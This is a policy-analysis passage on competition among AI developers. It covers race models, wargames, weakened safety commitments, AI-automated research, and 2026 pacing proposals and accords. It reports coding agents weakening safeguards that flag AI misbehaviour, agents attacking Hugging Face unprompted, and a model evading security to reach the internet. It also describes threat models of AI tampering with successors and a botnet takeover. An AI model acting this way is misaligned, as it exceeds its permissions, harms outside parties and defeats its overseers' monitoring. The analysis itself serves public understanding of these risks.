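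*Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022) explains that penalties for all unsafe development reduce corner-cutting in the middle zone but hold back useful work where the risk is low. In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) modelled developers who could choose whether to make a binding safety commitment and faced penalties only if they broke it. In the model, this reduced unsafe development in the middle zone without holding back useful low-risk work.

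### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

The prospects for an agreement between states differ greatly between two simple games. In each table cell, the first number is the payoff to the country choosing the row, and the second is its rival's.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each country does better by racing whatever the other does:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
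| **Race** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If its rival holds back, a country gets 5 by racing and 3 by holding back. If its rival races, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Both countries therefore race and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had held back. Trust does not help, because a country that is certain its rival will hold back still does better by racing. An agreement would have to change the payoffs, for instance through penalties.

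The stag hunt takes its name from hunters who can catch a stag only together, while each can catch a hare alone:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **Race** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

In this model, a country prefers to hold back if its rival does, and races only out of fear that the rival will race. If p is the probability that the rival holds back, the expected payoff is 10p for holding back and 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, for racing. Holding back is better when p is above 1/9, about 11%.

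*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a race to superintelligence is a stag hunt, which it calls a trust dilemma. The payoffs above come from the paper, but with the two unequal outcomes switched to correct an error in its printed table. As printed, the table would make holding back the best choice in every case, which contradicts the paper's definition of the game.

Katzke and Futerman begin by granting the case for a sprint, including the decisive military advantage, and assume that governments know what is at stake. A rival would then have reason to attack the project before it was finished. A system able to defeat a great power's armed forces would also threaten its owner if people lost control of it. A government or company that did keep control could escape democratic checks at home. A state would benefit from winning only if it avoided all three dangers, so they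 conclude that both sides should prefer mutual restraint.

Suppose a government values a safe victory at 20, mutual restraint at 10 and failure at 0. If its rival held back, it would prefer to race only when its chance of getting through all three dangers was above 50%, or about 79% for each danger if they are equally survivable. A government that put its chance at 90% for each danger would see a prisoner's dilemma, since its overall chance would be 73%. Disagreement over which of the two games applies is therefore largely disagreement about risk.

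A government that fears disaster may still race if it distrusts its rival enough. In one of Katzke and Futerman's examples, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States does not. It considers these outcomes equally bad, so racing looks less risky. If inspections or intelligence reduced the 20% to 5%, the United States would hold back.

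This is an extreme form of the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make others feel less safe, so they respond, and all can end up less secure. The political scientist Robert Jervis analysed it in a 1978 article that Katzke and Futerman cite for their trust dilemma. AI makes the problem worse where defence and attack look alike. If a government trains a model to find flaws in its own software, rivals have to consider that the model could also find flaws in theirs.

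*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes the race as a prisoner's dilemma. It argues that states care more about their relative capability than about absolute safety, because defeat by a rival is an immediate threat and misaligned AI is a future one. *Against racing to AGI* finds that the case for racing also relies on a prisoner's dilemma, but it rejects the payoffs that case assumes. It argues that racing is riskier and less rewarding than its supporters suppose, and that it makes opponents more likely to race too.

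A larger shared catastrophe does not necessarily deter racing. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, high risk rules out perpetual racing. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds the opposite for races in which coming second is very damaging, with players deploying early however large the catastrophe would be. The result depends on whether restraint reduces the danger. If a rival will deploy the same unsafe system anyway, a country that holds back gives up first place without making the disaster any less likely, so the size of the disaster does not affect its choice.

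*The Manhattan Trap* is persuasive if both governments expect superintelligence and fear losing control of it. The stag hunt breaks down if only one of them holds these views. A government that sees no danger in winning will race whatever the other does, and the cautious one, knowing this, will race too. President Trump's talk of an existential contest fits a prisoner's dilemma better than a stag hunt, and China's plans barely mention AGI, so it is doubtful that either government yet has the preferences that Katzke and Futerman assume.

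Different parts of the competition may also resemble different games. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a test of how language models behave in such situations, treats races for capability as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. On that view, projects would mainly need reassurance that others were adopting common testing standards before doing so themselves, but they would also need penalties or rewards to accept limits on speed.

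### What happens when people play the race

In the models, players choose sensible strategies or gradually copy successful ones, but people may do neither. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) compares people with leading language models in a repeated race between companies. In each round, a company advances one step by developing safely or one and a half by developing unsafely. The race lasts nine rounds on average, and every unsafe round adds to the chance that the company will lose everything it has earned. The language models adopted extreme policies, while the people varied more. A simulation that used language models in place of officials could therefore misrepresent how officials would behave.

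The most extensive role-playing evidence comes from Intelligence Rising, a game about the development of AI powerful enough to transform society as much as farming or the steam engine did. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, almost 200 hours in total. Most had 8 to 12 participants, though some conference sessions had up to 60. At least 39 games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so.

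Four teams play, two as the American and Chinese governments and two as technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. In each turn, which represents two years, a team takes up to two policy actions and divides its research effort between capabilities and safety. It can keep some of these choices secret. Teams have budgets as well as diplomatic, military and cyber power, and a facilitator decides what their actions achieve, sometimes by rolling dice. A final roll usually determines whether the most advanced AI is safe.

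Companies almost always began to race when research was public. They stressed safety when talking to governments but often neglected it themselves. In nearly every game, the facilitator gave the team about to deploy the most advanced AI an explicit chance to delay. No team delayed over immediate safety concerns, even though many players knew the risks well.

Governments usually reacted late. Theft of models or research secrets was among the most common events, and in quite a few games the side that was behind attacked to stop the leader from finishing. A few games ended with a side using nuclear weapons. These attacks are consistent with the fear in *The Manhattan Trap* that a rival would rather risk war than accept permanent defeat.

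Agreements to slow down or develop the technology jointly were rare. When players reached one, the facilitator asked each party privately whether it would comply, and usually at least one cheated. Cheating was easier if the players had put less effort into verification. The better outcomes nearly always involved coordination, often including a pause well before the most advanced systems. That is compatible with the finding that nobody delayed at the end, since stopping seems to be easier before a player is one turn from winning.

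The facilitators also came to believe that an agreement should guarantee the losing side's independence. Such a guarantee would reduce what *Racing to the Precipice* calls enmity. But the facilitators doubted that a state could easily trust the guarantee, because a winner with overwhelming power could break it.

These games are better at showing which sequences of events are possible than how often they would occur. The three facilitators helped design the game, ran it and interpreted it, and they completed documentation forms for only 17 of the 43 sessions. They built the game so that companies would race ahead and create problems unless governments acted early, so governments' slow response partly reflects the rules.

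The players are another source of bias. Most were young, educated and from Europe or North America, and many were recruited through groups already interested in AI risk. Teams playing China tended to be cautious about safety, but this reflects how the players imagined the Chinese government and is weak evidence of what it would do. No player had to answer to voters, shareholders or an army. After the last turn, a team that had broken an agreement also never had to deal with the others again.

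## How competition creates risk

Competition causes harm when pressure from rivals leads a developer to take less care and someone is hurt as a result. In 2025 and 2026 there was plenty of pressure, and there were several cases of reduced care. Hardly anyone has traced a case from a rival's advance to actual harm, so most claims about these dangers rest partly on inference.

### Shorter tests and conditional promises

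A developer that spends an extra month testing a model releases it a month later, and customers may move to a rival in the meantime. If it skips that month, testers may miss a dangerous ability, such as skill at hacking, before the model reaches millions of people. In April 2025 The Decoder, an AI news site, noted reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4, its leading model of 2023. According to the Financial Times, some testers had days for work that had once taken months. The reports didn't document any resulting harm. OpenAI was also automating its tests, so it could have run as many checks in less time, although automated tests mostly look for dangers that someone has already thought of.

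Commercial pressure grew in 2026 as OpenAI and Anthropic prepared to go public. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models* reported that, within two weeks, both companies warned that AI was outpacing regulation, released their most powerful models yet and filed confidentially for stock-market listings. In September, Fortune (2026) quoted an insider who said that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors.

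Large developers publish safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous abilities they test for and the precautions each one requires. Two of these frameworks make some precautions depend on what rivals do. In the 2025 update to its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI wrote that it "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably meaning more protective than the rival's. The framework counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

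The clause makes sense for one company, because a safeguard achieves little if criminals can get the same help from a rival's model, but it is more worrying for an industry. Read loosely, it would let OpenAI reduce its safeguards to just above those of the least careful developer of a high-risk model. That developer would then set the minimum for every company with a similar clause. OpenAI has promised to announce any adjustment, so outsiders would at least know about it.

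Anthropic made a deeper change to its policy in February 2026. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company replaced its promise to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required precautions in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version still current in December, separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It added that this had not yet happened. PC Gamer reported that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing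 ahead".

In the February version, Anthropic promised to delay dangerous development "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead", according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). The leader in *Racing to the Precipice* similarly uses its lead to take more precautions, and cuts them when the runner-up is close. Leads were narrow in late 2026, so a promise that binds only a clear leader may rarely apply.

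*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by someone who pushed for the change, argues that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. On that view, the company gave up the appearance of a firm promise more than a real constraint. Conditional promises can also help competitors cooperate. Anthropic has committed to following its stricter recommendations when it is confident that other relevant developers are doing so, which is the kind of assurance that players in a stag hunt need.

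### Models that companies hold back

Companies have delayed releases without waiting for their rivals. In August 2026 OpenAI slowed the release of a model called Astra because it could not rule out dangerous hacking abilities. Anthropic said its own strongest models needed no pause if it followed the safeguards in its latest risk report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). By early September OpenAI was promising to release Astra broadly soon, but would initially limit its strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

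Doubts about newer models are more serious. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Axios, 24 November), Mills (2026) reported, based on more than two dozen sources, that many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. In some tests, these models had proved difficult or impossible to control. Some employees thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted to stop training new models. Employees also feared that executives would choose profits over safety. OpenAI responded that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

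Worried employees are more likely than contented ones to talk to a reporter, so the article cannot show how widespread these doubts are. The companies had also held back the models it describes, rather than releasing them over their staff's objections. Six days later, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Both companies held models back, so rivalry does not make restraint impossible.

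A company that pauses releases can still use its unreleased models internally. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that in August, Anthropic's staff were already relying heavily on an unreleased "Model 2" for coding and generating data. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

### Stolen models and hidden warnings

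Strong security slows research because it restricts who can access a model and what they can connect it to. A developer in a hurry may therefore put off strong security. A thief who copied the model's weights could then run it without the owner's safeguards. The owner would also lose its lead, which would make the race closer.

In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing files about the company's AI chips and data centres to benefit China. The files were not model weights, and the case does not show that Google had neglected security to move faster. Anthropic told Mills that it had delayed the start of training for a recent model to allow for more security.

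Rivalry also raises the security each developer needs. If AI systems come to automate AI research, Anthropic's policy recommends protection at roughly the fourth of the think tank RAND's five security levels, which is strong enough to resist very capable attackers. The policy bases this recommendation on the strongest plausible attackers outside a credible industry-wide safety regime. Members of such a regime would not have to protect their model weights from each other, so an agreement between rivals could lower each one's security costs.

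Developers keep their training methods and unreleased models secret because competitors could copy them, but this information could also warn others of danger. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), when the evaluation group METR assessed how fast Anthropic's research was speeding up, the company redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative. OpenAI's chief scientist writes in *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) that OpenAI hid the written reasoning of its first reasoning model from users in 2024. It did so mainly to avoid training pressure that might teach the model to disguise its thoughts, but also to stop rivals from training their own models on that reasoning.

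Outsiders learned of Model 2 because Anthropic described it in a public report, but companies choose much of what they disclose, and other developers may repeat a mistake that nobody told them about. Secrecy also adds to the delay in getting evidence to governments. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warned in July 2026 that conclusive evidence may arrive too late for policymakers to use, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

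### Handing AI research to AI

Pachocki, who helps to direct OpenAI's research, attributes its work on recursive self-improvement to competition. He believes that recursive self-improvement is "the only way to remain at the frontier of AI research". But he doubts that greatly speeding up the field is the right collective choice, and hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common.

Agents, AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps, already do much of the work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, estimated that the company's agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours without human help, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13% to 35%. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reported that results varied widely with the type of work. Agents succeeded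 at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

The increase may partly reflect researchers getting better at choosing which tasks to delegate, not just greater ability. Some researchers complained about the agents' judgement and "AI slop". People came up with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that OpenAI examined, but the company's coding agent helped generate key insights for the next version.

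Anthropic's model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude counted as leading when it completed most of a task from a broad instruction under human supervision, and it provided some of the ratings behind this figure. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at 1.9 times their historical rate on clearly defined tasks (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration, but it had no controlled experiment to confirm this.

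Faster research leaves less time to react because tests, laws and negotiations do not speed up with it. The table shows what METR's figures would mean if they applied to AI progress in general.

| Speed of progress relative to the past | Time needed for what used to be a year's progress | Progress a rival makes during a three-month safety test, in months at the old speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 months | 3 |
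| 1.5 | 8 months | 4.5 |
| 1.9 | 6.3 months | 5.7 |
| 2.8 | 4.3 months | 8.4 |

At a speed of 1.9, a government that needs a year to pass a law would face nearly two years' worth of new capabilities in that time. Acceleration also gives developers more reason to cut tests short, as the last column shows. If its rivals have sped up too, a developer that spends three months on a test falls almost twice as far behind them as it would have before.

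Anthropic's policy sets a threshold at double the normal rate of progress. In its example, models' effective training resources normally grow ninefold in a year. At double the rate they would grow 81-fold, which is two years of normal growth in one. METR's estimate is close to that threshold, but Anthropic's measure covers capabilities in general, not just clearly defined tasks, and requires a plausible link to automation. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the relevant abilities are getting harder to measure, so a company could cross such a threshold before it was sure it had done so.

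Automation can also weaken oversight. People who supervise many agents at once cannot read everything the agents produce, and a developer that fears falling behind has a reason to check less. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI reported in October 2026 that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. Anthropic's policy describes the worse possibility that AI systems inside a company tamper with the training of their successors and with the evidence about those successors' safety. The OpenAI report makes this easier to imagine, but it does not establish that a model has tried to corrupt its successor.

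### Whether competition caused the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, during internal security tests at OpenAI, a large group of AI agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, without being asked. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was small, but *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that more capable agents with similar aims could have caused a catastrophe.

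The immediate cause was technical. OpenAI had trained its models to respect certain values, but Pachocki writes that the agents failed to apply them in this new setting. A monopolist using the same training methods could have had the same failure. Amodei reports similar but less severe incidents across the industry, including at Anthropic, which suggests a problem with current methods. Competition could still be a deeper cause, because all these companies face the same pressure to hurry.

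Competition may have left OpenAI less prepared for the incident. The company later strengthened monitoring and restricted its agents' internet access, and a developer with more time might have done so earlier. This is conjecture. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* describes an outside investigation that focused on what the agents did, and reports no finding that staff skipped precautions to save time.

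There is better evidence that competition made the response harder. OpenAI and Anthropic paused some evaluations while they added safeguards, according to Fortune (2026), but kept developing new models. In July, nearly 1,400 employees of technology companies signed a letter asking the American government to prepare for a coordinated slowdown. The letter, reprinted in the newsletter of Anthropic co-founder Clark, says that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Pachocki and Amodei both signed, although each has considerable power to slow his own company. Some investors dismissed such appeals as an attempt by the leading companies to get rules that would protect them from competition.

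OpenAI did more safety work despite the pressure. EconoTimes reports that contributions to safety and alignment rose 77% between January and September, the largest absolute increase of any research area the company tracks. OpenAI attributed the increase partly to the aftermath of the incident. But the figure doesn't measure whether the work succeeded, and Ethan Perez, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, wrote after the investigation that "no lab has a robust solution".

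### Military haste and fear of a breakthrough

Armed forces also face a choice between testing and speed. If commanders expect an enemy's AI to find targets faster than their staff can, waiting for reliable tests looks dangerous. They may then deploy a system that makes mistakes, or give people too little time to correct them.

Pressure on suppliers is the best-documented part of this sequence. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the American military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The Department of Defense cut its use of Claude and labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Hours later, OpenAI announced an agreement to provide models for classified military networks, as Axios reported in March. OpenAI says it shares many of Anthropic's concerns, so the deal does not prove it accepted the uses Anthropic refused. But Anthropic lost a customer by refusing,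 and the military still had a supplier.

Fear of a rival's breakthrough could be dangerous even if no one used a faulty weapon. A government might receive reports that a foreign developer is about to automate AI research. If it cannot inspect the developer's unreleased models and believes the gap will soon be too large to close, sabotage or a military strike may seem safer than waiting, even if the reports are wrong. In the Intelligence Rising games, the trailing side sometimes attacked for this reason, and the missile race of the 1950s shows how badly one great power can misjudge another's progress. These examples are evidence that such a sequence is possible, but they don't establish how a real government would respond.

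### Power for the winner

The winner of an AI race could endanger people even if its AI worked exactly as intended. Suppose a company keeps its best model for itself and uses it to improve the next one faster than rivals can. Customers and governments come to depend on the company, so their threats to leave or regulate it lose force. A government that controlled the company would gain the same advantage over its own citizens.

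Part of this process is already visible, since the companies use stronger models than they sell. Mills reports that some people want the leading companies to keep the most capable AI in-house for safety and give outsiders access through particular products. This would reduce misuse by the public but leave the greatest abilities with a few executives. Pachocki warns of "extreme concentration of power" if a few people with a large computer can do what once took thousands of experts. Fortune (2026) reports that in 2023 the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio called control by a few companies the "number two problem", after existential risk.

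Competition protects against this danger because customers can switch between developers and a government can compare one company's claims with another's. This is a reason not to merge all the projects into one. But models of racing suggest that developers can usually do less for safety when they have more competitors, and a decisive victory by one project would end the competition and leave a monopoly.

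In June, the software developer Willison (2026) quoted a critic who proposed that the laboratory with the best model should give others access to it, but not use it for frontier AI research itself. A rival could then use the model to build a better one and take the lead, so the critic was wrong to think that the frontier would stop advancing "by definition". The proposal would spread power more evenly, but it would not reliably slow AI development. Limits on speed that applied to every developer could leave the number of competitors unchanged.

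### Competing on safety

Amodei accepts that commercial competition can cause a race to the bottom, but argues that companies can also start a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) gives hiring as an example. When candidates join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists can have a similar effect, and competitors can adopt safety methods that Anthropic publishes.

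This account comes from a chief executive whose company's strategy depends on its being true, and he names neither the practices nor the companies. Other evidence gives it some support. Anthropic rose to the top of Apple's download charts in the days after it resisted the Pentagon. In a study described by Platformer, the evaluation laboratory Transluce tested chatbots on hundreds of thousands of simulated users in distress. Current models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic never explicitly endorsed suicide, while some earlier models did so in 2% or 3% of cases. OpenAI's GPT-4o encouraged delusions in 82% of conversations, compared with about 6% for GPT-5.6.

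Competition may explain only part of the improvement. The developers had also faced lawsuits over users' deaths, and Platformer suggests that the threat of being sued drives such improvements. One rival, xAI, also did not keep up, and its Grok 4.5 still reinforced delusions 36% of the time.

Buyers can reward safety only where they can see it. They notice a chatbot that encourages self-harm, but they cannot easily inspect the security around model weights or the behaviour of an agent inside a laboratory. The race to the top is therefore likely to do least to reduce the risks from theft, secrecy and the automation of research. Buyers also do not always want more safety. Some complained that Anthropic's models refused legitimate requests too often, and the company responded in September.

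Amodei also acknowledges that leading gives a company more influence over its rivals' safety practices but speeds up the whole field. He believes Anthropic's record justifies this tradeoff, though nobody can observe how fast or how safely the industry would have developed without the company. He has since come to want legislation and limits on the pace of progress as well, which suggests that he does not expect companies' example to be enough.

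### The cost of slowing down

Slowing AI progress could cause deaths by delaying medical treatments. Amodei, whose father died of a disease for which a cure arrived a few years later, believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Suppose that a one-year delay led to three million deaths because treatments arrived later. On average, the delay would still save more lives than it lost if it reduced the chance of a catastrophe that killed everyone by more than about 0.04 percentage points. Amodei thinks that an extra year would now make such a catastrophe less likely. He considered a slowdown pointless in 2023 because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about controlling advanced AI.

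Slowing AI development would do less harm to medicine if hospitals and drug regulators determine how fast medicine advances, since they could keep adopting existing models. Pacing development would also do less harm than halting it. Defence is a more urgent reason for speed. Pachocki calls it the strongest argument for quickly training much smarter models, since people will need powerful AI to protect computer systems from other AI and to guard against engineered diseases. He adds that this must not become an excuse for recklessness. The argument is most convincing for using the best existing models to repair weaknesses, and less so for building a new model that nobody can yet control and that could attack as well as defend.

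Amodei also opposes a halt because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. If democratic countries have to stay ahead, the time they can gain by slowing down among themselves is limited by their lead. If American developers used their lead of roughly nine months to slow to half speed while China kept its pace, China would catch up after 18 months, when American AI would be nine months behind where it would otherwise have been. A gentler slowdown would take longer to use up the lead but would gain the same nine months. Chinese developers might also slow down if they had fewer American advances to copy, which would add some time. Amodei hopes for "an extra year or two" to work on alignment, so he would need either a larger American lead or China's agreement to slow down.

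## Agreements between competing companies

Since 2023, rival companies have to some extent warned each other of dangers, adopted the same tests and promised to hold back unsafe models. None of their agreements so far limits the pace of development. One reason is distrust, and another is competition law, which may forbid rivals from agreeing among themselves on how fast to improve their models.

### Promises made before 2026

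In July 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety research and shared practices. Amazon and Meta joined the following year. In March 2025, the members agreed to tell each other about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in their models. They share this information in confidence, so outsiders can't judge how well the arrangement works.

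At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, later joined by four others, promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each company would say which risks it considered intolerable, and would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risks below that level. The signatories included most of the leading American developers and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI (now Z.ai).

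By March 2025, METR counted 12 companies that had published a framework, which was the easier part of the promise. Compliance with the rest is more doubtful. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul promises by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing safety information about it. Google said it was keeping its promises. Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its promise to pause even if its rivals did not is also hard to reconcile with the promise not to develop a dangerous model. Each company had set its own thresholds, and no one could penalise it for moving them. At the time of the Paris summit, Anthropic argued that governments needed to enforce the transparency of these plans.

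### Amodei's three steps

In September 2026, Dario Amodei proposed his pacing plan because he was worried by how much faster AI had been advancing since about that summer, as it helped to build its own successors. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

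As a first step, Amodei proposes that every frontier developer admit embedded evaluators from an outside organisation, such as METR. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess its training methods as well as its finished models. He considers this the key to verifying any promise about the pace of development. A tester who sees only a finished model cannot tell whether the company has secretly begun training the next one.

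The precedent for embedding evaluators in AI companies is banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside a bank alongside its staff. Bank supervisors have legal powers, but an evaluator invited by a company can work there only as long as the company consents. Amodei therefore wants governments to require every frontier developer to accept embedded evaluators. Anthropic committed to doing so without waiting for a government requirement, and it had begun working with embedded evaluators by the end of November.

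In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and speed limits. Amodei warns that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. In the third step, the United States would seek coordination with China while keeping export controls on chips. The steps need not come strictly in this order.

### A law with a speed limit

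On 30 November Amodei turned the plan into an outline for a federal law, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, summarises its five principles:

1. **Risk assessment.** A company would assess the risks whenever it began training a frontier model or using one internally, as well as at release, and would disclose serious incidents.
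2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or licensed private testers would examine models and could block both releases and internal training.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Outsiders would work inside each company, as in the September plan.
4. **A speed limit on recursive self-improvement.** A company would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days.
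5. **Pacing the frontier.** A company could not train or deploy a model above a capability threshold unless its safety and security had improved to match.

The newest idea is a speed limit, which would make each model wait a set time before it helps build its successor. With a 90-day wait, a company could complete a chain of at most four models a year, however quickly AI could otherwise do the work. A 60-day wait would allow six. The rule would barely slow a company that already takes several months to build each model and can keep using older ones in the meantime. It would have a much larger effect if AI became able to design and train a successor in a few weeks.

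A company could try to get around the limit by making each step larger, and regulators would need the fifth principle to catch this. It could also divide one large improvement into several too small to count, which regulators could catch only with a good measure of capability.

Amodei also wants the federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", so that states could adopt stricter rules. He wants companies that comply to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. Mowshowitz (2026) strongly agrees with both points in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, though he criticizes Anthropic's strategy.

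### What the companies have done

Anthropic has begun a weaker version of the speed limit. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research meant to make later ones more capable. Safety and security researchers can use it immediately. A 14-day limit would allow 26 successive models a year, so this is mainly a trial of whether such a rule is workable.

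The company has also postponed the first stage of training for its next generation of models from November to January at the earliest. According to *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026), it wants the time to protect the models' weights and improve their alignment, and will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied. No incident prompted the decision. Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work, having already moved dozens. Its pause on general releases is due to last until it has better classifiers, the filters that detect attempts to misuse a model.

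Amodei calls six weeks a "very substantial" delay when American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. He also describes the voluntary steps as experiments, so Anthropic has not promised to keep them. Investors did not seem alarmed by the announcement. Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading that day, though one morning is little evidence of how they would react to a much longer delay.

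OpenAI also delayed training, in September, after one of its internal models got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). That month Sam Altman backed safety evaluations, independent auditors and shared standards in his reply to Amodei, as Kanchwala reported in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* then called for common measurements and protocols for reporting incidents.

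Hours after Amodei's November essay, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published two principles in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. The first was that there should be limits on how far superintelligence, in the older sense of the word, can exceed people, though these could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved. The second was that developers should demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each new capability threshold. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, reports Altman and Brockman's argument that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding.

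In *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) calls this principle a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. OpenAI does suggest measuring perplexity, or how well a model predicts text it has not seen. But rivals would still have to agree on the score at which a model becomes too capable, and perplexity does not show whether people can control the model. Until the companies agree on a score, each can support the principle without giving anything up.

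Other leaders have offered support in more general terms. Parekh writes that Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft endorsed Amodei's September plan within hours, while Jensen Huang of Nvidia dissented and Washington called it a hoax. On 29 November, the day before Anthropic announced its delay, Google DeepMind credited a leap in its Gemini models to self-improvement, the process that Amodei wants to slow.

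The employees' letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), predates all these proposals. It asked the American government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, so that the option would exist if needed. It did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, covered the letter's launch on 28 July, and the number of signatories listed on its website later reached 1,171, all employees of frontier developers.

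The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, as well as senior staff from Google and Anthropic. They did not commit their employers or promise to stop work themselves. One of them, John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he would also like laboratories to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government became involved.

### The White House Accord

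Six companies made a joint commitment on 29 September 2026, when their leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Huang for Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that companies training and deploying frontier models should establish:

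1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks and should prevent models from hacking other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

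The accord is entirely voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that the companies should police themselves. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to establish safety standards, and accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", whereas Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the work as finished (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

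Deutscher (2026) points out in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that the companies already had several of the practices in place. The outside audits and board committees may add more, because they let bad news bypass the executives in charge of a release. On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

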